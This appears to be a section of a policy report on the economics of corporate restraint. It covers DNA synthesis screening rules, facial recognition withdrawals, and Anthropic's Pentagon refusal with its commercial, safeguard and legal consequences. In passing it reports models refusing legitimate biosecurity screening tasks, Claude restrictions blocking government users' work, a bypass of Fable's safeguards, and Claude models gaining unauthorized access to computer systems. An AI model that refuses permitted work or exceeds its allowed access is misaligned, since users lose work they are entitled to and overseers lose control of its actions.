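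The rule works on foreign suppliers because the American market is large. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that the US buys 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. They expect suppliers elsewhere to screen to keep American customers, although only some of those customers have federal grants. Large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, already belong to the IGSC even though China has no national screening policy.

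Suppliers responded to the framework by publishing statements that they complied. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is a single paragraph in which the company certifies its own compliance and promises to update the statement if anything changes. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* links to a list of such suppliers so that laboratories can find them. The framework gave suppliers a reason to advertise their screening, but it still relied on them to report their own compliance.

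### What delay did to early volunteers

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework, which left the framework's standing in doubt. On May 5, nine days after its first stage was due to start, he signed a new order that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace it. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after that deadline, and will not be in full force until October 2027.

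A supplier that began screening in April 2025 to keep its federally funded customers will therefore have paid for about two and a half years of screening before the rule fully applies. For the British supplier, that is between £260,000 and £940,000. A competitor that ignored the framework saved that money and lost no customers because of the rule. The early supplier has trained staff and working software, but it may have to adapt both to meet the new standard.

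Repeated delays also make firms less likely to believe the next promise, so two changes of plan in 2025 made it harder for officials to get firms to act early. Suppose the British supplier needs a year to build its checks, so it has to commit before it knows whether the rule will arrive on time. At the lower cost, it risks £105,000 a year to protect £200,000, so it should go ahead only if it thinks the rule has a better than 52.5 percent chance of arriving on time. A supplier that can set up its checks in a few weeks should wait until it knows.

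### The 2026 policy and the bills in Congress

The new policy is stricter than the one it replaced. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the details:

- Laboratories with federal life-science funding must buy from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
- Suppliers must check every order of 50 letters or more with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
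- They must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that a verified system hasn't authorized.

NIST will also replace self-certification with tests like the surprise ones that 36 suppliers failed. If it does this well, buyers will be able to tell good screening from bad for the first time.

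The penalties fall mainly on buyers. An institution that breaks the rule can lose its funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Many universities will probably find it safer to buy all their DNA from certified suppliers, even for laboratories without federal grants. This would raise g well above the share of orders the government pays for.

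A supplier that sells only to private customers still has little reason to screen, and about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomes the policy but objects to this gap and hopes that suppliers will choose to screen everyone. The bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work. A later president could also change the policy, as happened to the previous policy.

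Only Congress can close the gap permanently. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, which would require suppliers to screen their orders and customers regardless of who is paying. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by early December, and both will have to be reintroduced if they don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. NTI is already aiming for the next Congress.

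Suppliers that screen orders want the law to require screening. Mehta and Hopkins call it relatively rare for an industry to support requirements on itself, and name Twist and Ginkgo among the companies that have endorsed bills. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA makers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The AI companies have a commercial interest too. If someone used a chatbot to plan a biological attack, a DNA supplier's check might stop the attack at no cost to the AI company.

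### Europe and Britain

The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would make every business selling synthetic DNA in the EU screen its orders. National authorities would inspect suppliers, and fines could reach 5 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

RAND Europe compared the proposed law with weaker options over ten years and estimated a yearly net benefit of €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for making screening a condition of EU research funding, and €4.6 billion for a law that covers everyone. The amounts depend on guesses about attacks and accidents that have never happened, and one of the study's funders, Sentinel Bio, campaigns for screening. The ranking is more believable than the amounts, because a dangerous customer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders.

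Britain has relied on screening guidance since October 2024, and neither suppliers nor customers face a penalty for ignoring it. A study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. When asked about the study in Parliament, the science minister, Lord Vallance, said in February 2026 that the think tank had been invited to present it to his department (Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026)). The government has also worked with RAND Europe to survey suppliers about screening policy.

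British suppliers can therefore ignore their own government's guidance, but they risk losing American university customers from 2027 if they don't meet the US standard.

### Who gains when everyone must screen

If a law required every supplier to screen orders, screening would no longer win customers, because nobody could legally sell without it. Firms that had screened voluntarily would no longer be undercut by those that hadn't, and they might also benefit from their rivals' higher costs.

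Small suppliers have the most reason to worry, because a company with 2,000 orders a year might need an expert for only a few hours a week but still has to find and keep one. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could entrench the big companies. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) argue in *Competitive Compliance* that uniform rules would instead let careful firms of any size compete on equal terms, and that free screening software has already made compliance much cheaper. But the software helps only with the sequence check, which was already the cheap part.

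AI could make checking customers, the expensive part of screening, cheaper. Acelas and colleagues gave five AI models and two human experts the same 41 customers to check, each with a simulated order for a dangerous sequence. The experts took 15.6 minutes per customer, which cost $14.04. The best model cost $1.18 per customer, including a person's review of its report. It correctly decided whether to raise a concern 90.2 percent of the time, against 89.0 percent for the experts, a difference too small to matter with so few customers.

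The saving would be smaller in practice because the experiment left out writing to customers and checking the documents they send back, which may account for much of the £73 that a flagged order costs. All 41 customers were based on real researchers with public records. In a further test with a fabricated customer, eight of ten model set-ups accepted its false affiliation. A co-author of the study works for a company that sells screening software.

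The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both leading models, because they refused the task so often on biosecurity grounds. The study used models from Google, xAI and other companies instead.

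## AI developers: how customers responded to restraint

Many AI customers can switch models almost as easily as the researchers who dropped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from their screening study. A developer that turns down work or limits its product will therefore lose some customers, and it gains overall only if its restraint attracts others. An early test came in 2020 with facial recognition software, which compares a photograph of a face with a database of faces.

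### Police facial recognition

In June 2020, as Americans protested the killing of George Floyd by police in Minneapolis, three large companies pulled back from selling facial recognition to police. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition at all. Amazon barred police from using its face-matching service, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until the country had a law governing it that was grounded in human rights.

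Police departments had many other suppliers. According to CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020), Clearview AI, NEC, Cognitec, Ayonix and iOmniscient meant to keep their police customers, and the research firm Gartner had counted more than 80 vendors worldwide. Gartner analyst Nick Ingelbrecht said the three companies that pulled back were "not very significant players" in the market, while facial recognition was the smaller firms' "bread and butter".

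The companies with the least to lose were therefore the ones that held back. Clearview, which searches billions of photographs taken from social media and other websites, was bringing in $16 million a year by early 2025 and had yet to make a profit, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*. Clearview's revenue was equal to about 0.01 percent of the $143 billion Microsoft made in the year to June 2020. Consumer Reports quoted the philosopher Evan Selinger, who thought it fair to question how much money IBM was giving up but welcomed the pressure on its competitors. Amazon and Microsoft followed IBM within days, but specialist firms such as Clearview didn't.

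IBM returned to part of the market within three years. Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that in 2023 the company signed a £54.7 million ($69.8 million) contract to build a biometrics system for the British Home Office. The work starts with fingerprints and later adds face matching for immigration officers and police. In 2020 IBM had said that searching a whole database for one face was the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance. It told Wilding that the British system couldn't process video and wasn't for mass surveillance, and that the company still didn't sell general-purpose facial recognition. The contract was worth more than four times Clearview's yearly revenue, so IBM stood to gain much more from this sale than it gave up by leaving the American police market.

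Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, and the ban is still in the service terms of AWS, its cloud division. The ban covers police departments' criminal investigations but not searches for missing persons. A former employee has sued in Britain, alleging that Amazon sold face matching to British police anyway. Amazon says it has kept its word, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Microsoft still makes each new user of its face service confirm that the service won't be used by or for an American police department.

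Clearview has since moved into federal work. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project has collected documents on contracts between Clearview and US immigration agencies from September 2025 and February 2026. The withdrawals cost the big three very little and left police with nearly as much choice as before. Any gain in trust was probably small too, since few people choose a cloud provider for its policy on police use of facial recognition.

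### Claude's rise to first place

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 was much more visible to ordinary customers. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and lost a contract worth up to $200 million. Within hours OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal and said the deal had the same core limits.

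Claude's iPhone app ranked 131st among free apps in the United States on January 30, according to Digiday's *In graphic detail*. On February 28, the day after the contract ended, it reached first place and pushed ChatGPT into second.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports the app-data firm Sensor Tower's estimates of daily downloads for that weekend. Claude's US downloads rose 37 percent on Friday, February 27, and another 51 percent on Saturday, doubling in two days. On Monday, March 2, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Spending on subscriptions inside the Claude app rose 28 percent on Friday and 25 percent on Saturday.

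The most widely repeated figure was a 295 percent rise in US removals of the ChatGPT app on February 28 from the day before. The base was not stated, but few people delete an app on a normal day, so even a large percentage rise can mean a small loss of users. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes ChatGPT each day, it would have lost an extra 0.8 percent of its users over the four days to March 3, when removals averaged three times their usual level. Lee's other figures suggest a loss of about that size. ChatGPT's daily users in the US were 2 percent lower than the week before, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

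Daily estimates like these are rough. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's US downloads fell 5 percent on Sunday, March 1, while Similarweb, another data firm, estimated that they rose 3.67 percent.

The order of events helps separate customers who were rewarding Anthropic from those who were punishing OpenAI. On the Friday, when Anthropic's refusal was the main news, downloads of both apps rose, ChatGPT's by 14 percent. On the Saturday, after OpenAI's deal, ChatGPT's downloads fell 13 percent and its one-star reviews rose 775 percent. Digiday's article also reports a measure of how positively people talked about the two companies. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. OpenAI's fall accounted for about 70 percent of the 8.9-point increase in the gap between them.

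Much of Anthropic's gain therefore depended on OpenAI doing the opposite on the same day. Customers would have had much less reason to switch if OpenAI had refused too, or had waited a month. The refusal was also unusually easy for customers to value because it partly protected them, as Apple's refusal to unlock an iPhone did. Any American could be a target of domestic surveillance.

Customers gave less attention to restraint that was harder to see. Digiday points out that Anthropic loosened its safety rules in the same week, dropping a firm pledge to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't guarantee they were safe. That pledge would have protected many more people than the Pentagon limits do, but dropping it didn't stop Claude from reaching first place.

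### How long the shift lasted

Claude held first place in the App Store for less than two weeks. TBPN Digest (2026) reported on March 9 that ChatGPT had retaken the top spot, and attributed Claude's run more to the news than to lasting adoption. At its peak Claude was getting about 1 million downloads a day, while ChatGPT had about 55 million in a month.

Claude's gain in users outlasted its rise in the ranking. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief, measures each app's share of daily users among the seven largest chatbot apps in the US. Claude's share rose from roughly 4 percent in February to 10 percent in March, and its downloads nearly tripled. Apptopia's head of research said this looked like "a step function, not a trend line". By May the share was about 17 percent, according to Apptopia's June brief.

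| Claude's mobile app in 2026 | Before the refusal | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank among free iPhone apps, US | 131st (January 30) | 1st (February 28) | Behind ChatGPT (March 9) |
| Share of daily chatbot app users, US | 4% (February) | 10% (March) | 17% (May) |
| Monthly revenue worldwide | $7.5 million (January) | $92 million (May) | $97.2 million (July) |

Downloads of Claude's app peaked before revenue did, as the app earned more from its existing users. *Claude's App Revenue Is Up 2,500%* (Nelson, 2026) puts worldwide downloads at about 20 million in April and 18 million in May, when revenue was the highest yet. *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (凤凰网, 2026) cites estimates from another firm, AppMagic, that downloads fell 3.5 percent from June to July, to 16.6 million, while revenue rose 8.8 percent.

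People who came to Claude mostly didn't leave ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share of daily users had been falling by about 2.5 points a month, from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent in February. In March it fell hardly any faster, by 3.3 points to 38.7 percent. Apptopia concluded in its June brief that Claude wasn't taking ChatGPT's mobile users, even though the share of those users who also used Claude had risen from 1.4 percent in January to 3.7 percent in May. In January, 58.3 percent of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, and that proportion later rose.

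By summer the boycott had no obvious effect on the market figures. In June ChatGPT's share of daily US users rose for the first time in eleven months, according to Apptopia, although its number of users fell slightly. The whole category was slowing, and by Apptopia's September brief most chatbot apps were losing US users.

### Advertising, new features and a growing market

Claude was already climbing the App Store rankings before the Pentagon dispute. In early February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Accounts of their effect differ. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude ranked 42nd before the advertisements and stayed in the top ten afterwards. TBPN Digest puts the rise at roughly 26th to 18th and attributes the bigger jump to the Pentagon dispute.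 Lee's figures imply that Claude was outside the top 20 as late as February 22.

By any of these accounts, Claude had gained about 90 places or more before the refusal, and the refusal added the last few. But an app needs many more downloads to move from 20th to first than from 131st to 100th, so the change in rank understates what happened in the last week of February.

Claude's earlier growth gives a better way to estimate the effect. Its share of daily US users roughly doubled from just under 2 percent in December to about 4 percent in February. At that pace, it would have reached about 5.7 percent in March. It reached 10 percent, which leaves about 4 points for the refusal and everything else that was new that month. Lee mentions one other change, a feature that made switching easier by importing a user's memories from a rival chatbot. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app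 after Pentagon saga* also points to several product launches that had made Claude popular with businesses. The trend is uncertain because it rests on only two months.

Claude's share rose another 7 points between March and May, but the dispute was no longer fresh by then, so this growth is harder to credit to the refusal. Better products and word of mouth are more likely causes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that less than half a percent of visits to Claude's website came from paid clicks, though this excludes people who saw a television advertisement and typed in the address. The share of new users still active after six months also rose, from 25 to 45 percent.

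AppMagic's figures put Claude's monthly mobile revenue about $90 million higher in July than in January. If the refusal caused a tenth of that increase, it was bringing in about $108 million a year by July, and at that rate would match the lost $200 million contract in about two years. If it caused a fiftieth, matching the contract would take more than nine years. These figures are also revenue, not profit, and the difference matters especially for AI. TBPN Digest cites a calculation by Cursor, which sells a competing coding tool, that Anthropic was supplying up to $5,000 worth of computing on a $200 subscription to its coding assistant, Claude Code.

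T, the gain from buyers' trust, was therefore clearly positive in the short run and may have been large enough to cover the cost of the refusal. Ford got a worse result from its 1956 safety campaign, but its main rival was advertising speed, whereas Anthropic's main rival had just signed the deal Anthropic turned down.

### What business buyers wanted

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and their behavior changed more gradually. Digiday reports that in March 2026, 56 percent of the customers of Ramp, a corporate spending company, that paid for generative AI were paying Anthropic, up from 29 percent a year earlier. OpenAI's share was 84 percent, down 2 percent. The shares total more than 100 percent because many companies buy from both, which is one reason OpenAI's share could stay almost level while Anthropic's nearly doubled.

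Nearly all of that year came before the Pentagon dispute, so the refusal can explain little of the gain. Claude's reputation for writing code is a more obvious reason. Being blacklisted by the government could also deter customers, even those who like the supplier's principles.

Anthropic seems to have made only modest claims that safety attracts customers in its October 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public, though it has reason to make that case to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who worries about AI risk, found that it presented a grand mission while trying to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He thought it played down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic expected restraint to be its main selling point, it would probably have emphasized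 it in the prospectus, but a prospectus also has to reassure investors who fear that a company will give up profits for its principles.

App rankings and corporate spending don't show how much buyers would pay for safety itself. A fair test would offer the same model with and without a safeguard that mainly protects other people, at different prices. In June 2026 Anthropic unintentionally came close to running this test when it added a new safeguard to its best model and some of its largest customers objected.

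### Thirty days of data

Many banks, hospitals and law firms buy AI on terms called zero data retention, under which the supplier checks each request as it comes in and then discards it. On June 9, Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models, beginning with Fable 5, and started keeping business customers' requests and answers for 30 days. The change did not affect ordinary subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

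Anthropic's reason was that checking requests one at a time misses the most sophisticated misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack can split the work into dozens of innocent-looking tasks across several accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also mentions thieves who use a company's stolen passwords, whom the supplier can spot only by a change in the account's behavior. To find either, the supplier has to keep the data long enough to compare it.

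Anthropic's data retention requirement gave customers some protection, but most of the benefit went to potential victims elsewhere, while the customers bore the inconvenience. Companies in regulated industries often have to tell their clients about every supplier that stores their data, rewrite contracts and limit who may read privileged or unpublished material. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms were unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them.

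Customers also had alternatives. In August the testing firm Artificial Analysis put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol one point behind Fable 5 on its index of ability and estimated that it cost less than half as much to use, according to 凤凰网. That month OpenAI also announced Private Safety Processing, a way to look for misuse without keeping customers' requests. The next day an Anthropic employee confirmed that Anthropic was preparing something similar, The Stack reported.

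Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards at the start of September. The system lets customers store their Claude logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the logs for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sends alerts to the customer. No one at Anthropic has to read the logs. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. Customers must also provide the staff to investigate alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

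Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 customers on the design, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Its announcement includes a lot of praise from them, and one writes that "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". Anthropic chose which customers to quote, but they agree closely that they valued control over their own data. A buyer's guide, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, likewise advises anyone sending private data to an AI service to protect themselves by finding out where the company stores it, how long it keeps it and what it does with it.

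The new system probably protects everyone else a little less. A bank whose password has been stolen will act on the alert, but if the customer itself is misusing the model, the alert goes to the people responsible. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible customers, which should exclude most front companies, but a dishonest employee on the security team could still ignore a warning. Until their new safeguards are ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention. By Anthropic's own argument, it can't detect misuse spread across several sessions during that time.

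The cost of the 30-day rule is hard to separate from Anthropic's other troubles that summer. Revenue rose 45 percent, from about $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $16.8 billion in the third, and Mowshowitz considers that growth slow by the company's standards. He lists data retention among the causes, along with disappointment over several Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and perhaps a seasonal dip. Most of the public had never heard of the rule, but if it took even one percentage point off the growth, it cost Anthropic about $116 million in three months, more than half the maximum value of the Pentagon contract.

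### The limited release of Mythos

Anthropic sold a model it had first held back, and the retention rule was one of the conditions of sale. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release publicly, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected organizations could use it to look for flaws in their own systems. FIS, whose software helps banks move money, has tested Anthropic's most advanced models this way through Project Glasswing.

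Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public. It kept the less restricted version for vetted organizations, and did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Offering both versions lets the developer keep some of the sales it would otherwise lose. A vetted bank, for example, can buy the less restricted model to find security holes in its own software, while the public buys the one with safeguards.

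When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it said it was responding to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Safeguards annoy honest customers when they block legitimate work, which can happen because a user who wants to repair a security flaw asks for much the same help as one who wants to exploit it.

### The charge of marketing

A company that warns its product is dangerously good is also claiming that it is good. Critics of Anthropic have long said that its warnings are advertising, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson partly sympathizes with them. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), he notes that the company called Mythos too dangerous to release and then sold a version of it two months later, and he asks why Anthropic would release Fable if Mythos was so dangerous.

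Thompson thinks the warning was probably justified. He found Fable far more impressive than its competitors, could well believe that it was better at exploiting security flaws, and thought a cautious release made sense. He attributes the eventual release to economics. AI companies spend billions on models that Chinese competitors soon copy and give away, so a company that doesn't sell its best model quickly may never recover its costs. In his view, Anthropic's sincere belief in its commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively.

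Anthropic's later conduct gives both sides some support. Shortly after Fable's release, someone found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was uniquely dangerous, although Anthropic was talking about one narrow technique and not everything Fable could do. On the other hand, the company reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, an embarrassing disclosure it didn't need to make if it only wanted to seem powerful.

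Holding back a model can also make commercial sense when the model isn't dangerous. Thompson notes that the industry doesn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand. A company in that position might offer a large, expensive model to a few rich customers first and call it caution. From outside, this would look the same as a genuine safety delay. If the company kept the restrictions after it had enough capacity to drop them, that would be one sign that safety was the reason. Anthropic has so far done this with Mythos.

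Before Anthropic was founded, many researchers accused OpenAI of using restraint to seek publicity. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released increasingly large versions over the following months and the full one that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so the attention could not immediately bring it customers, though Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019. OpenAI may have been sincere in its warning but wrong about the danger.

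Google got little credit from customers for withholding Imagen, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When it described Imagen in May 2022, it released neither the program nor a public demonstration, citing the risk of misuse and harmful biases in the training data. Three months later a start-up, Stability AI, gave away a similar program, Stable Diffusion, which anyone who wanted to make pictures could use instead.

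The break-even condition depends on whether a warning brings in customers, whatever the motive behind it. The Mythos warning won Anthropic attention and the chance to show the model to large companies before competitors had an equivalent. But Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter after Fable went on sale, and the retention rule that came with the model drove away some of the most cautious buyers. The summer's sales are also a poor measure of the warning's effect, because within days of the launch a US government order forced Anthropic to switch off both Fable and Mythos for every customer.

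## AI developers: how governments responded to restraint

With the June 2026 order, the US government acted against Anthropic alone for the second time in four months. In February it had blacklisted the company over limits on military use of Claude that the government had accepted for about two years. Both episodes bear on whether restraint earns an AI developer regulatory favour (R), as volunteering seems to have earned some American factories fewer inspections.

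### The Pentagon changes its terms

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave commercial customers, and allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks a target without a person deciding.

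The limits did not visibly harm Anthropic at first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the company signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses, Anthropic was refusing things the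 law allowed, so this was restraint in the full sense.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

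Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work that had nothing to do with defence. He made the formal decision on March 3, under two laws. On March 4 the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei that included a new draft of the contract.

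### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the blacklisting. OpenAI said the contract let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, the wording Anthropic had refused. It said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, largely by citing existing laws and Pentagon policies. The models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI controlled. Within days, after heavy criticism, OpenAI said the two sides had added an explicit ban on deliberately using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

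In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Anthropic had just lost the contract to OpenAI, so he was not neutral, but the two companies had promised different things. A supplier gives up nothing by banning what the law already forbids, whereas Anthropic's limits applied regardless of the law.

OpenAI's filters might still have been more effective in practice than Anthropic's limits. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its limits, so it was relying on the Pentagon to keep its word.

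### What the blacklisting cost

The contract itself would have been a small part of Anthropic's revenue. At its full value of $200 million, it would have brought in $100 million a year, an amount Anthropic was taking in every 13 hours by the third quarter of 2026.

The wider ban was far more expensive. Anthropic told the court that if the ban stood in full, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers asked what the ban meant for them. One partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

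Anthropic made these estimates for a lawsuit, so it had reason to make them large, and a court suspended most of the measures within a month. But even a small chance of a loss that size adds substantially to the expected cost of refusing. If Anthropic had expected to lose the $200 million contract for certain and had seen a 10 percent chance of losing another $2 billion from a blacklisting, its expected cost would have been $400 million, twice the value of the contract.

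### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. In Washington, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the other label and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25.

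Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, which violates the First Amendment. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. In it, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned of hidden "backdoors", but the government later backed away from that claim. Anthropic can't change or switch off a model after delivering it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version first. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could buy its AI from anyone it liked, but she objected to the penalties it had added.

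In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority applied a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and a dispute over whether the contract covered a military operation already under way had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. Katsas rejected the free-speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. He also wrote that the president and Hegseth must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

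Lin had read the same incidents differently. The refusals the government cited most had occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

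The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Katsas held that the 2018 wording requires no bad intent. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, quotes his test in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

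Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. That reading could also apply to OpenAI if the Pentagon ever objected to its safety filters.

The government's best argument, which doesn't depend on malice, is that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), his reply to the August ruling. An army does need to know that its tools will work, but this is mostly a reason to choose another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with. The need for reliable tools can't justify barring contractors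 from unrelated business with Anthropic.

If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but not from their other work, and Trump's government-wide ban stays blocked. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

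Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take Anthropic's case, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. These cases don't show how often the court lets such rulings stand, so they give only modest support for the prediction.

The courts' disagreement matters for the payoff of restraint. If Lin is right, the government tolerated Anthropic's limits until the company argued for them in public, then punished it for doing so. Customers rushed to Claude because the argument was public, so the publicity that produced the gain from buyers' trust (T) would also have caused the loss of regulatory favour. If Katsas is right, silence wouldn't have helped, and any supplier that keeps a limit the Pentagon dislikes takes the same risk.

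### The order to switch off Fable and Mythos

Meanwhile, the government had become interested in Mythos, the model Anthropic was holding back from the public. Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model before letting outsiders use it, and later gave government partners access. News outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Amodei met White House officials on April 17, and the company called the talks productive. This was the closest Anthropic's restraint came to earning it favour in Washington, although officials probably valued the model's abilities more than the company's caution.

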